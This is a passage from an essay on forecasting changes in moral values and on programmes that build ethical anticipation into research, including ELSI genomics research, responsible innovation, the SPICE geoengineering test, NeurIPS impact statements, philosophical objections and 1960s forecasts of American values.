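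Influence can also make the no-change benchmark look better than it should. Suppose 40 per cent approve today, and the model's answers keep pushing people towards that figure. With the same values of *y* and *k*, approval rises only to 47 per cent, so the benchmark's error is 7 points instead of 10. A researcher who didn't allow for the model's influence might conclude that people's values are naturally stable.

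A model trained on forecast values, as Qiu and colleagues propose, would therefore push people towards a future its developers had extrapolated instead of holding them to the morality of its own time. People might have rejected that future if they had been left to argue about it.

Researchers would need to estimate *k* to separate a model's forecasting skill from its influence. They could randomly assign volunteers to use different models, including one that declines to give moral opinions, for a year and survey everyone before and after. This would measure the direct effect on users but miss the effect on the people those users talk to.

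## Anticipation inside research programmes

Nobody has to act on a warning from an ethicist outside the laboratory. Since 1990, several public funders have tried to solve this problem by paying for anticipation as part of the research. The oldest such programme, in American genetics, has run for more than 35 years, long enough to compare what its researchers looked for with what happened.

### The ethics budget of the Human Genome Project

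In autumn 1988 James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told reporters that part of its budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. In *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) connect this decision with the history of eugenics, which had led to forced sterilisation in the United States and helped to inspire the Holocaust. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began in 1990.

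ELSI received 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget in its first year, about $1.5 million, and roughly 5 per cent after that. Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum in 1993. By 1995 the programme was spending $6.3 million a year, more than any other single source gave to bioethics research, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. The institute is the part of NIH that runs the programme.

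The 1990 call for proposals listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions, commercialisation and past misuses of genetics. These are mostly issue forecasts, since they concern things people already valued.

A workshop in January 1991 reduced the agenda to four questions. Three were practical questions about how to introduce genetic tests into medicine, keep the results confidential and prevent discrimination. The fourth, which comes much closer to a change in values, was how the project might affect people's concepts of "disease", "normalcy" and "humanness". For example, if people come to see carrying a gene as a kind of illness, they may decide that prospective parents have a duty to be tested.

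ELSI grants funded a study of what doctors assume about normality and another of what genetics means in popular culture. But advisers who reviewed the grants in 2000 found very few philosophical, theological or sociological analyses. Dolan and colleagues suggest that NHGRI's interest in bringing genomics into clinics may partly explain why so little work examined the wider effects on society. Forecasting values would have meant predicting, for example, what share of Americans in 2010 would blame parents for having a child with a condition they could have tested for.

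### From a task force to a law

The programme's best-known success is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It bars American health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and bars employers from using it to decide whom to hire, fire or promote. The work behind it went back 17 years:

- **1991:** The ELSI working group, a panel of experts that guided the programme, sets up a task force on genetic information and insurance.
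- **1993:** The task force recommends that insurers should not use genetic information to deny or limit cover, and that everyone should have access to basic health care.
- **1995:** The working group and a breast cancer partnership publish recommendations against genetic discrimination. Members of Congress introduce several bills, and some of the drafters take the recommendations into account.
- **1996:** A federal law stops health insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as an existing illness.
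- **2008:** Congress passes the Act.

The working group had identified the right issue early. ELSI's contribution to the law is harder to judge, since patient groups and geneticists also campaigned for it. The Act is narrower than the task force's proposals, because it does nothing for universal health care and leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance. It also makes it difficult to check whether the original fear was justified. If genetic discrimination by health insurers stays rare, the law may be working, or insurers may never have been very interested in discriminating.

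Congress did not need a new value to pass the Act. It applied an old one, fair treatment, to a new kind of information.

### Did the ethicists change the research?

Many genome scientists thought the money spent on the ELSI programme was wasted on speculation, and one critic called it welfare for bioethicists. Boyer and McEwen respond in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* with cases where the programme changed what scientists and doctors did. Both directed the programme, so they presumably chose favourable examples, but the examples are specific enough to assess.

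In 1995 it became clear that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers worried that someone might identify the donor, which would expose the donor's relatives too. The project then wrote new consent rules and recruited more donors, but about 70 per cent of the finished sequence still came from one man.

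The programme had more influence on other decisions. In 1991 it funded seven studies of screening prospective parents for cystic fibrosis genes. The results informed a 1997 NIH conference, and two medical associations based their guidelines on the conference's recommendations. When scientists began the HapMap project on human genetic variation in the early 2000s, ELSI researchers helped decide which populations to sample and how to label them. They also insisted on consulting the communities involved, which slowed the project.

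The dispute over stored tissue is the most interesting case for forecasting values. Scientists had long reused old tissue samples without asking the donors, provided the samples carried no names. In 1995 a group that included ELSI researchers recommended that scientists get new consent or an official waiver. Many scientists objected to the cost and delay. Nearly 25 years later, according to Boyer and McEwen, most people in the field accepted the protections as appropriate, and researchers routinely asked for consent to future use when they first took a sample.

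The ELSI researchers had helped to change a norm without forecasting that it would change. Part of the reason it changed was that companies began selling DNA ancestry tests and it became much easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous samples, which hardly anyone had foreseen. It was partly luck that the 1995 recommendation held up well.

Boyer and McEwen add that work people once dismissed as too speculative has often proved the most influential. Early studies of inherited genetic enhancement, which seemed fanciful to some, now inform debates about gene editing. Their claim may be right, but testing it would require also counting the speculative projects that led nowhere.

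### Paying for one's own critics

The other long-running complaint is that ELSI researchers depend on the institution they are supposed to examine. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand and may have been a joke. The events of 1996 are better documented. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics, and Andrews resigned in protest. After an outside review, the remaining members resigned too. The committees that replaced the group mostly advised on grants.

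Dependence on a funder can also limit which questions researchers ask. The first list of topics for research on the genome project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) left out whether the project deserved so much public money. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises the criticism of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thought the ELSI programme did too little to steer the research itself. Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'*, argue that placing ethicists inside genome projects grew out of efforts to confine ELSI to anticipating and addressing public concerns.

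Defenders answer that ethicists who work near the science hear about problems sooner, and that any American scholar can compete for a grant. Dolan and colleagues point out that before the programme, policymakers had almost no literature to use on the social effects of a new technology. But they think agencies outside NIH should make the policy. That seems a sensible division of labour, though the funder still decides which futures scholars study.

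### Anticipatory governance

In 2003 Congress required the national nanotechnology programme to include research on ethical and social concerns. Some of the resulting funding went to a centre at Arizona State University led by the political scientist David Guston, who developed an approach called anticipatory governance. It aims to build society's ability to manage a technology while there is still time. Guston does not treat anticipation as prediction. The approach is partly an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because people who have practised thinking about several futures should respond faster to whichever one arrives.

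The approach relies on three capacities:

- **Foresight** means working out several plausible futures. The centre wrote short descriptions of imaginary products, including a brain chip, and had scientists check that they were plausible.
- **Engagement** means discussing those futures with the public. In 2008 the centre and its partners held a citizens' forum on human enhancement at six sites across the United States.
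- **Integration** means bringing social scientists into laboratories. In a project led by Guston's colleague Erik Fisher, they regularly asked researchers what decision they faced, what they were taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow.

The three might work together on the brain chip as follows. Scientists confirm that a chip could record attention. Citizens who read the description say they would hate their employer to see the recordings. A social scientist then raises this with an engineer, who looks for a way to process the data inside the chip so that no employer receives it.

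Fisher's project reported changes in laboratories, including new experimental set-ups and safer waste disposal. These changes were modest, and several concerned safety, so a good safety officer might have raised them anyway. Participants in the citizens' forum became less confident that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, so a poll taken only at the start would have been a poor baseline for a value forecast.

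### Responsible research and innovation

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out a similar approach in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), which became a standard reference for responsible research and innovation (RRI). They describe four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a project's possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means researchers and funders examine their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means involving the public and other affected groups early, and responsiveness means changing course as a result.

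Thorstensen (2019), in *Responsibility for Assistive Technologies*, lists some of the questions they recommend: how the risks and benefits will be distributed, what other impacts people can anticipate and how these might change, and what people do not know and might never know. The list does not include whether people in 20 years will still regard the benefits as benefits, though a team could easily add that question. Thorstensen, who wanted to assess devices for elderly people, would have the people affected help define what counts as a benefit. This is better than letting an engineer decide but, like the TechEthos consultations, it covers only present values.

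### The SPICE balloon

The main case in the 2013 paper is SPICE, a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its scientists were studying whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Engineers planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose and spray water from it, to learn how such a system behaves in the wind.

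The water was harmless, so an assessor looking for hard impacts would have found almost nothing. But the research councils funding SPICE expected controversy and made the test conditional on a review. In June 2011 an independent panel asked whether the team had met five criteria:

1. It had identified the risks of the test and made them acceptably low.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
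3. The team had a clear plan for communicating the purpose of the project.
4. It had described possible future uses and impacts, and arranged to keep them under review.
5. It had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on the first two and wanted more work on the rest. The councils postponed the test that September, while campaigners called for them to cancel it. The team called it off in May 2012. The project's leader said this was because there were no agreed rules for geoengineering experiments and because people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar technology. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

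This is good evidence that anticipation can alter a decision. The review was one of the causes. It delayed the test long enough for other objections to matter, and it could do so because the councils controlled the money. Macnaghten chaired the panel, so the published account comes partly from a participant.

The case is weaker as an example of forecasting values. Critics did predict that people would feel less need to cut emissions once they believed geoengineering could work. In public workshops about SPICE, most participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but few were comfortable with ever using the particles. Nobody estimated how those views would change after a successful test, although supporters of the habituation argument would expect them to soften.

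In 2025, after the cancellation, another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes that future geoengineering programmes spend 5 per cent of their budgets on independent ELSI research.

### Horizon 2020 and after

The European Union had funded its own version of ELSI research since 1994. In Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, it made RRI a theme for the whole programme. It also turned RRI into a set of "keys": public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education, with governance on some versions of the list. Anticipation is not one of them. A project could publish its papers freely, recruit more women and visit schools, and so satisfy several keys without anyone thinking about the future at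 all. (EU money did pay for explicit anticipation elsewhere, including ETICA and the TechEthos trial of ATE.)

In *Adapt or perish?*, Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) argued that officials had introduced the label "responsible research and innovation" before it had a clear meaning. They thought its emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and collaboration with industry was new, but its anticipatory side was not. Researchers who need to show economic benefits are not well placed to ask whether people will still want those benefits.

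Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated ethics, open access or public engagement. The sub-programme for responsible research and innovation (RRI) had received about €460 million, around 0.6 per cent of the programme's budget. Its successor, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), has no such sub-programme and no longer uses RRI as a general theme. Horizon Europe kept some parts of RRI as separate policies, such as open science and a requirement for universities to have gender equality plans.

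Public engagement often fails when someone has to act on it. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) note in *Making the invisible visible* that start-ups and regulation have dominated some workshops for interested groups. Members of the public raise questions about the good life, but organisers have rarely turned these into plans.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tried a much less demanding form of anticipation. It required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society.

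For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 broader impact statements. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. They covered bias, privacy, jobs, the environment and technical matters such as efficiency, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. These were again issue forecasts, made by thousands of people who mostly had no training in forecasting or ethics.

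There is little evidence that the statements changed any research. Authors wrote them shortly before submitting their papers, when most of the work was finished. Under the conference's rules, an inadequate statement did not lower a paper's score, though reviewers could separately flag ethical concerns. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. Researchers can complete that item faster than they can write a paragraph, but they may also think less about those effects.

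The statements could still be useful as a record. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) provides a dataset of all 1,898, which are in effect dated predictions about AI. Researchers could select the specific predictions, check which consequences had appeared by 2026, and list the major effects that nobody mentioned. If the more careful statements were no better as predictions than the others, conferences would have less reason to ask for them.

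### Funding in 2025 and 2026

ELSI has survived a difficult period for American science. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* reports that by November 2025 the Trump administration had frozen or terminated nearly 2,500 NIH grants, 120 of them in genetics and genomics. Legal challenges restored some. According to Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*, the government also disbanded NHGRI's communications office in April 2025, along with a history programme whose work covered the influence of eugenics on genetics. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* recounts that the administration then proposed cutting the NIH budget for 2026 by 40 per cent, but Congress passed a small increase.

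The legal minimum gives ELSI some protection, but only as a share of NHGRI's spending on outside research. In 2023 that share was $23.5 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Hutter (2026) reports in *Director's Update* that the institute's whole budget is $663.2 million for 2026 and that the President has proposed $620 million for 2027. If Congress agreed and the institute spread the cut evenly, the minimum for ELSI would fall by about 6.5 per cent.

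In June 2026 NIH announced plans to invite another round of ELSI proposals, with applications due in February 2027 (*Research on the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) of Genomics* (2026)). A private funder is also paying for a two-year study of which areas of bioethics have lost federal support (Greenwall Foundation, *The Future of Bioethics*).

RRI has no comparable guarantee. It has no European sub-programme of its own, so it depends on national funders and individual projects. But the idea behind it is still spreading. Karabin and colleagues note that a 2022 US law requires a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation to include ethical and social considerations in funding proposals. In *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, Greenbaum (2026) sees ELSI researchers moving from studying consequences to helping design the institutions that govern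 genomics, and warns that working so closely with scientists can make them less critical.

Some of the research Greenbaum reviews could be the start of real forecasting of values. One team surveyed nearly 5,000 American adults about genetic testing, genome editing and other technologies. People's acceptance of evolution and their moral commitment to promoting health predicted their support for these technologies better than political party or education did. A single survey cannot show how opinion is changing, but a funder with a guaranteed budget could pay to repeat it.

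## Whether future values can be known in advance

Some philosophers think that forecasting values cannot work or isn't worth an ethicist's time. Several of their objections apply to any discussion of a technology that does not yet exist, while others are specific to values.

### When "if" turns into "then"

In the mid-2000s, ethicists were debating whether nanotechnology would let people live forever or connect their minds to machines. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) complained that many of them first said a technology might become possible, then treated it as certain when they described a consequence that seemed to need attention now.

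One of his examples is that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That question is legitimate, but it easily becomes the claim that anyone who doubts today's research on immortality is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Extrapolating from past progress is another way that forecasters come to treat a possible technology as a certain one. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The minutes included a projection that the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from selecting letters on a screen to communicating thoughts. In 2023, researchers reported implants that let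 paralysed people produce 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The projection was too optimistic, but by less than Nordmann's criticism suggested. His distinction still partly holds, because these implants detect attempts to speak and do not read thoughts.

Nordmann also criticized an argument of Bostrom's that has held up better. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who assumed there would be no human-level AI by 2050 was making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as a trick that shifted the burden of proof, but today Bostrom's advice looks much more sensible than Nordmann's dismissal of it.

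Nordmann's other main complaint is that ethicists have limited time. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, but thought too much of this work was about things like mind-reading devices. Ethicists had paid much less attention to deep-brain stimulation, which already helped people with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip observed that the most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, because such debate made their promises more credible.

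To remedy this, they proposed that ethicists examine the quality of promises, which later researchers tried to do with plausibility tests. They also proposed discussing particular technologies instead of "nanotechnology" as a whole, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips, for example, raise different questions.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on what matters most, whether or not it is current or likely. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, makes a similar point by comparing a headache today with advanced cancer a year from now. Rueda adds that future technologies may worsen existing problems. For example, enhanced soldiers might make war worse.

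To compare two issues, an ethicist could multiply three numbers: the probability that the issue will arise, how serious it would be, and how much difference early work would make. If early work would help equally with both, an issue with a 2 per cent chance of arising that is 100 times as serious as a present problem deserves twice as much attention. If the real chance is 0.2 per cent, it deserves only a fifth as much attention as the present problem. Roache is right that a low probability is no reason to ignore an issue. But the comparison depends on that probability, which ethicists rarely estimate, and Nordmann complains that they write as if it were close to one.

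The German philosopher Armin Grunwald gives speculation a more limited role. Ethicists may speculate if they distinguish what they know from what they assume, but Grunwald calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Explorative philosophy examines what visions of the future mean and what they imply about human beings. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, similarly finds unrealistic examples harder to justify in applied ethics than in moral theory.

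Rueda describes a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson about a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes people's intentions only when they are about to do something gravely wrong. Philosophers can use it to ask whether the freedom to do evil is worth having, but it would be a poor basis for regulating brain implants.

Keeping speculation out of applied ethics has a drawback for anyone interested in how values change. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can draw attention to important values that people would otherwise ignore and raise questions they would not otherwise ask.

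The problem of the lost "if" affects both kinds of forecast. An issue forecast depends on the technology arriving, and a value forecast about a technology also depends on people responding to it in a certain way. If a device has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the market, and a 30 per cent chance of changing a certain value if it does, the chance of both is 6 per cent. The problem does not affect forecasts that extrapolate from opinion polls without assuming any new technology.

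### Popper on the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the idea that history follows laws that would let people predict its course. The part of the argument that matters here has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
3. Nobody can therefore predict history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

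The second step is the crucial one. Someone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it.

Values often depend on discoveries. A forecaster in 1920 who knew nothing of the link between smoking and cancer had little reason to expect that hosts would stop offering guests cigarettes. Moral arguments create a similar difficulty. If a forecaster knows exactly which new argument will persuade people in 2050, and finds it convincing, the argument already exists and may start persuading people now.

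But predicting people's moral attitudes is easier in one respect than predicting their discoveries. Forecasters can describe a future moral attitude without sharing it or knowing what will cause it, whereas they can't describe a future proof in full without already having the proof. Popper also accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions. For example, they could forecast how people will view embryo editing if safety trials succeed, and how they will view it if the trials fail.

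Popper's argument therefore most weakens forecasts of new values, such as explainability, which few people had reason to care about before opaque machine-learning systems existed. It also limits forecasts of ethical issues, since early ethicists of genetics could warn about privacy in general but could not foresee that anonymous samples would become easy to trace. It least weakens forecasts of familiar attitudes over a decade or so. For example, the statistical forecasts of American opinion were slightly more accurate than assuming no change in their first real test, and they did not require predicting any discoveries.

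### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

Popper also discussed how a prediction can affect the event it predicts. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy helps bring about its own fulfillment. Danaher applies the idea to forecasts of a society without privacy. Supporters of such a society can cite the forecast to argue for weaker privacy laws, and opponents can campaign to prevent it. Danaher accepts that this is a danger for all studies of the future and sees no way to avoid it entirely.

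A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would come to accept constant recording if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that each percentage point in a published forecast alarms opponents enough to lower the result by half a point. If *f* is the published forecast, the result is

60 − 0.5 × *f*

Suppose a published forecast of 60 per cent acceptance would lead to only 30 per cent acceptance, while a forecast of 40 per cent would lead to 40 per cent and so be correct. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will remain correct after publication if the outcome changes smoothly with the published figure. But finding it is difficult because the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

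Issue forecasts are often meant to help prevent the problems they predict. An ethicist who warns that a home camera will expose its owner hopes the designers will prevent it. If they do, the warning was useful, but anyone who later checks it will find no problem and may count it as a false alarm. To score the forecast fairly, researchers would have to record what the designers changed and why.

The effect of a value forecast depends on its audience. Few Americans can have changed their view of abortion because of a forecast in an academic journal. A forecast that governments, campaigners or widely used AI systems repeat could have much more influence.

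### Imagining a foreign morality

In *If and Then*, Nordmann argued that people cannot imagine themselves as other than they are. Nordmann's later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, applies this to values. By the time a new technology is part of daily life, its users will have absorbed it into their values and will judge it differently from how people judge it today. Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge their technology by present standards, and thinks people today cannot imagine having become people with different values.

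Nordmann accepts preparing for surprises. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station because they know aeroplanes crash. They prepare for accidents in the world as it is, whereas a techno-moral forecaster tries to describe a different world. Nordmann thinks this can even keep people from noticing what is already happening. For example, fracking, an old idea, surprised energy policy experts who were watching for the latest scientific breakthroughs.

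The charge of paternalism applies mainly to issue forecasts, because an ethicist who makes them judges future devices against a checklist of today's values. A value forecaster can predict people's moral views without prescribing them. If value forecasts worked, ethicists could use them to find where present standards might no longer fit. The charge therefore gives ethicists a reason to attempt value forecasts, provided that people can imagine a morality unlike their own.

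Philosophers and psychologists use the term "imaginative resistance" for the difficulty people have in imagining that a moral view they reject is correct. The philosopher Kendall Walton made well known the example of a story that states as plain fact that a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers refuse to accept this even as fiction, though they accept stories about dragons or time travel. Similarly, a forecaster might be able to imagine brain implants in every head but not a decent society that sees nothing wrong with reading other people's thoughts.

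Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists describe foreign moralities all the time. A historian of science can work out what it was like to believe that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, without sharing that belief. Danaher also cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan's comparison of Buddhist and Western liberal communities. Western liberals tend to approve of righteous anger, while Buddhists usually deny or play down its value. Either group can learn to describe the other's view.

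Danaher therefore thinks imaginative resistance is a greater problem for people who ask which values humanity should adopt than for those who ask which it will adopt. He suggests that forecasters could even come to feel the appeal of a different morality by taking a present value to its extreme, for example by imagining caring about robots as much as about people.

This reply answers the claim that nobody can describe a foreign morality. It is less helpful for choosing between several described moralities, because historians can correct their mistakes using letters and court records, and anthropologists can ask the people they study, but forecasters can't consult anyone from 2076. Taking present values to extremes also produces only exaggerated versions of them.

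People might underestimate the chance of a future they find repulsive, so resistance may bias forecasts even when it doesn't prevent them. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to rate how likely and how repulsive they find possible attitude changes, then checking years later whether the repulsive ones happened more often than the volunteers expected. The problem mostly doesn't affect issue forecasts, since the forecaster can keep present values throughout.

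### What would count as a bad map?

Danaher also replies to critics who call axiological futurism hopelessly speculative. He says it aims to map the values people could come to hold and to plan for them, not to predict which will prevail. Objections to precise prediction would then not apply to it.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) defends anticipation in a similar way and distinguishes four approaches to it. People can try to predict the future, choose a desired future and plan towards it, explore several possible futures, or examine the visions of the future that already circulate. Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticisms are mainly about prediction, an approach that researchers in responsible innovation reject. But people exploring several futures still take some assumptions for granted, so Urueña recommends that they first ask who is promoting each vision, what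 it assumes and whose interests it serves.

Urueña's advice gives one way to identify a bad map. If every scenario in a set assumes that companies will sell brain implants, and none includes a society that decides against them, the set presents a choice as a fact. But this standard concerns how people make the map, and a carefully made map can still leave out what actually happens.

The finished map also needs a standard that penalises a team for including everything. Researchers could divide the share of actual changes that the map included by the share of all candidate changes that it included. Suppose a team considers 40 possible changes in values and includes the 20 it thinks realistic. If ten of the 40 later occur, and the map included eight of them, the score is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. A team that included all 40 would score only 1, the same as guessing. Changes outside the original 40 would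 need a separate count, since the map was supposed to prevent such failures of imagination.

Researchers could also check reliability without waiting decades by giving the same evidence to several teams and comparing their maps. If the maps had little in common, they would reflect the teams that made them more than the future.

Danaher's mapping reply still leaves a need for probabilities, because a government that prepares for only a few of the mapped possibilities has in effect judged them more likely or more important than the rest. The reply therefore justifies searching for possible values, but gives no reason to trust a forecast of which will prevail. Issue forecasters can defend their lists of possible problems in the same way, and those lists need the same penalty for including everything.

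### Watching values change: Google Glass

Another response is to look for moral change that has already begun. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried this with Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. Google began selling it to selected users in 2013 and stopped selling that version in early 2015, after many people objected that wearers might be filming them.

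Kudina and Verbeek start from the Collingridge dilemma as it applies to changing values. They consider techno-moral scenarios too speculative to be reliable. The main alternative is to treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and regulate it step by step, but they object that this gives up on anticipating its effects. They want a method between the two.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019) analyze online comments about Google Glass to interpret how people express the value of privacy when they respond to the device. They base their method on the theory of technological mediation, according to which technologies help to shape how people perceive the world and what they care about. A researcher using this approach asks what people mean by privacy once they have the glasses in mind, rather than starting with a fixed definition and counting violations of it.

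Kudina and Verbeek found that people gave privacy new meanings in these discussions, a process the two call "morality in the making". Someone who never minded being seen in a café, for example, may object to a stranger recording the conversation there without any visible sign. That person now expects a kind of privacy in public that nobody needed to claim when strangers could only look and listen.

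In principle, the approach avoids some of the objections. The device already exists, so researchers don't have to predict a discovery. They also don't have to imagine an unfamiliar morality without help, because members of the public are already putting new ideas into words. The "if" they start from is also much less speculative. Kudina and Verbeek accordingly claim only a modest form of anticipation.

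People who comment online are not a representative sample, and many of those discussing Google Glass had presumably never worn it. Interpreting their comments can show that a new meaning of privacy exists, but not how many people share it or whether it will last. People may also say one thing about a strange new device and behave differently once their friends own one. Studying online comments also requires a product, or at least a convincing demonstration, for people to comment on, so the method can't be used for technologies that are still in the laboratory.

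Researchers could now check whether the new meanings lasted, because Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica have since sold millions of camera glasses, which look much more like ordinary ones. A team could compare comments about these glasses with those about Google Glass, and survey a random sample of the public to see how common each idea of privacy has become. The early comments were a useful sign of a lasting change if people still object to secret recording in cafés, but a forecaster who relied on them would have predicted the wrong value if that objection has faded as the glasses spread.

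## Forecasts made in the 1960s of American values in 2000

In the mid-1960s, researchers began to forecast what Americans would value in 2000, and those forecasts can now be checked. The most systematic came from a University of Pittsburgh project in 1965 and 1966, in which the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher brought together philosophers, economists and sociologists. The Carnegie Corporation and IBM funded the project. Its book, *Values and the Future* (1969), was probably the first systematic attempt to forecast how technology would change a country's values. Danaher later revived this ambition as axiological futurism.

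Most forecasters in the 1960s preferred to predict technology. *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay in *Time*, called social and political changes "far harder to forecast". Rescher agreed, writing in 1967 that tools for predicting changes in values were "sadly lacking" (Rescher, in *The Future as an Object of Research*). Past trends seemed a poor guide when technology was changing so fast, and nobody had a working model of social change. Rescher therefore recommended systematically questioning experts, who might notice causes whose effects had barely begun.

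### How a value rises or falls

Reason's *Values and the Future*, a review of the book in a libertarian magazine, summarises its theory of value change. Baier wanted any statement about values to specify who holds them, how strongly, and by what standard to appraise them. Rescher classified the ways in which a value can change. Applied to privacy, the main ones would be roughly these:

- People start or stop valuing privacy (acquisition and abandonment).
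- Privacy gains supporters in some parts of society or loses them in others (redistribution).
- People care about it more or less than before (emphasis and de-emphasis), or move it above or below another value, such as convenience (rescaling).
- They apply it to something new, such as computer records (redeployment).
- They expect more of it before they are satisfied (restandardisation).
- They pursue it through different goals, such as secure data instead of high fences (retargeting).

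Rescher explained these changes in terms of costs and benefits. People who hold a value spend time, money or effort on it, or at least speak up for it, because they expect it to benefit someone. They "oversubscribe" if they exaggerate the benefit or invest too much, and "undersubscribe" if they do the opposite. Other people then press them to change how much they invest, often without attacking the value itself. Thrift could change this way, because as a society gets richer, saving every scrap takes as much effort as before but prevents less hardship. People may then become less thrifty even if nobody argues against thrift. A forecaster could use this theory to predict future values from expected costs and benefits, but neither Rescher nor Baier explained how to measure those costs and benefits.

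The project also included a game that simulated social planning, described in *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1966). The game covered 20 technologies that seemed likely by 2000, including fertility control, drugs that alter personality, household robots and a 100-year life span. Two groups of planners decided how much to spend on speeding up each technology, one aiming to maximise national income and the other to increase human freedom. Other participants then played people living in 2000 and judged the two resulting worlds.

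The two groups of planners made similar choices. Reason's reviewer attributed this largely to their shared values, since they came from places such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and Harvard. Participants who played teenagers, the poor and the elderly favored the freer world more than those who played housewives, middle-class workers and the cultural elite. Because these were professionals in 1966 imagining what a teenager would want, their choices are not evidence of what teenagers in 2000 would want.

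In the book's introduction, the writer Alvin Toffler predicted a new profession, the "value-impact forecaster". Before a government funded a line of research or a company released an invention, these specialists would explain the moral choice involved. Toffler expected every company and government agency to need them. Some ELSI researchers and ethicists now do similar work, but value-impact forecasting never became a profession.

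### Rescher's questionnaire

Rescher also used a questionnaire to forecast which values would change by 2000. The reviewer for Reason reports the results but doesn't say who answered or how many people responded.

| Expected to rise | Expected to fall |
|---|---|
| Humanitarianism and internationalism | Patriotism |
| Intellectual virtues, reasonableness | Domestic virtues |
| Civic virtues, public service | Personal responsibility |
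| Group acceptance | Independence, self-reliance |
| Social welfare, social accountability | Economic security, property rights, personal liberty |
| Aesthetic values | Faith in progress, optimism about solving human problems |

The reviewer explicitly confirms only that social accountability was forecast to rise and that individualism, property rights and personal liberty were forecast to fall. The order of the published list implies the directions for the other values.

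Overall, the respondents expected Americans to become more cooperative and less individualistic. This was close to the outlook of many intellectuals at the time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000 drew up its own list of values. Rescher noticed that this list emphasised social values and virtues of ability but left out traditional virtues of character (Rescher (1967), in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*).

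### Kahn and Wiener's long trend

The Commission published its first papers in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In one of them, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, identified 13 trends that had already lasted for centuries, including urbanisation, population growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. The first on their list was an increasingly "sensate" culture, a term they took from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin. A sensate culture is worldly, secular, practical and inclined to value pleasure, in contrast to one centred on religion and the supernatural.

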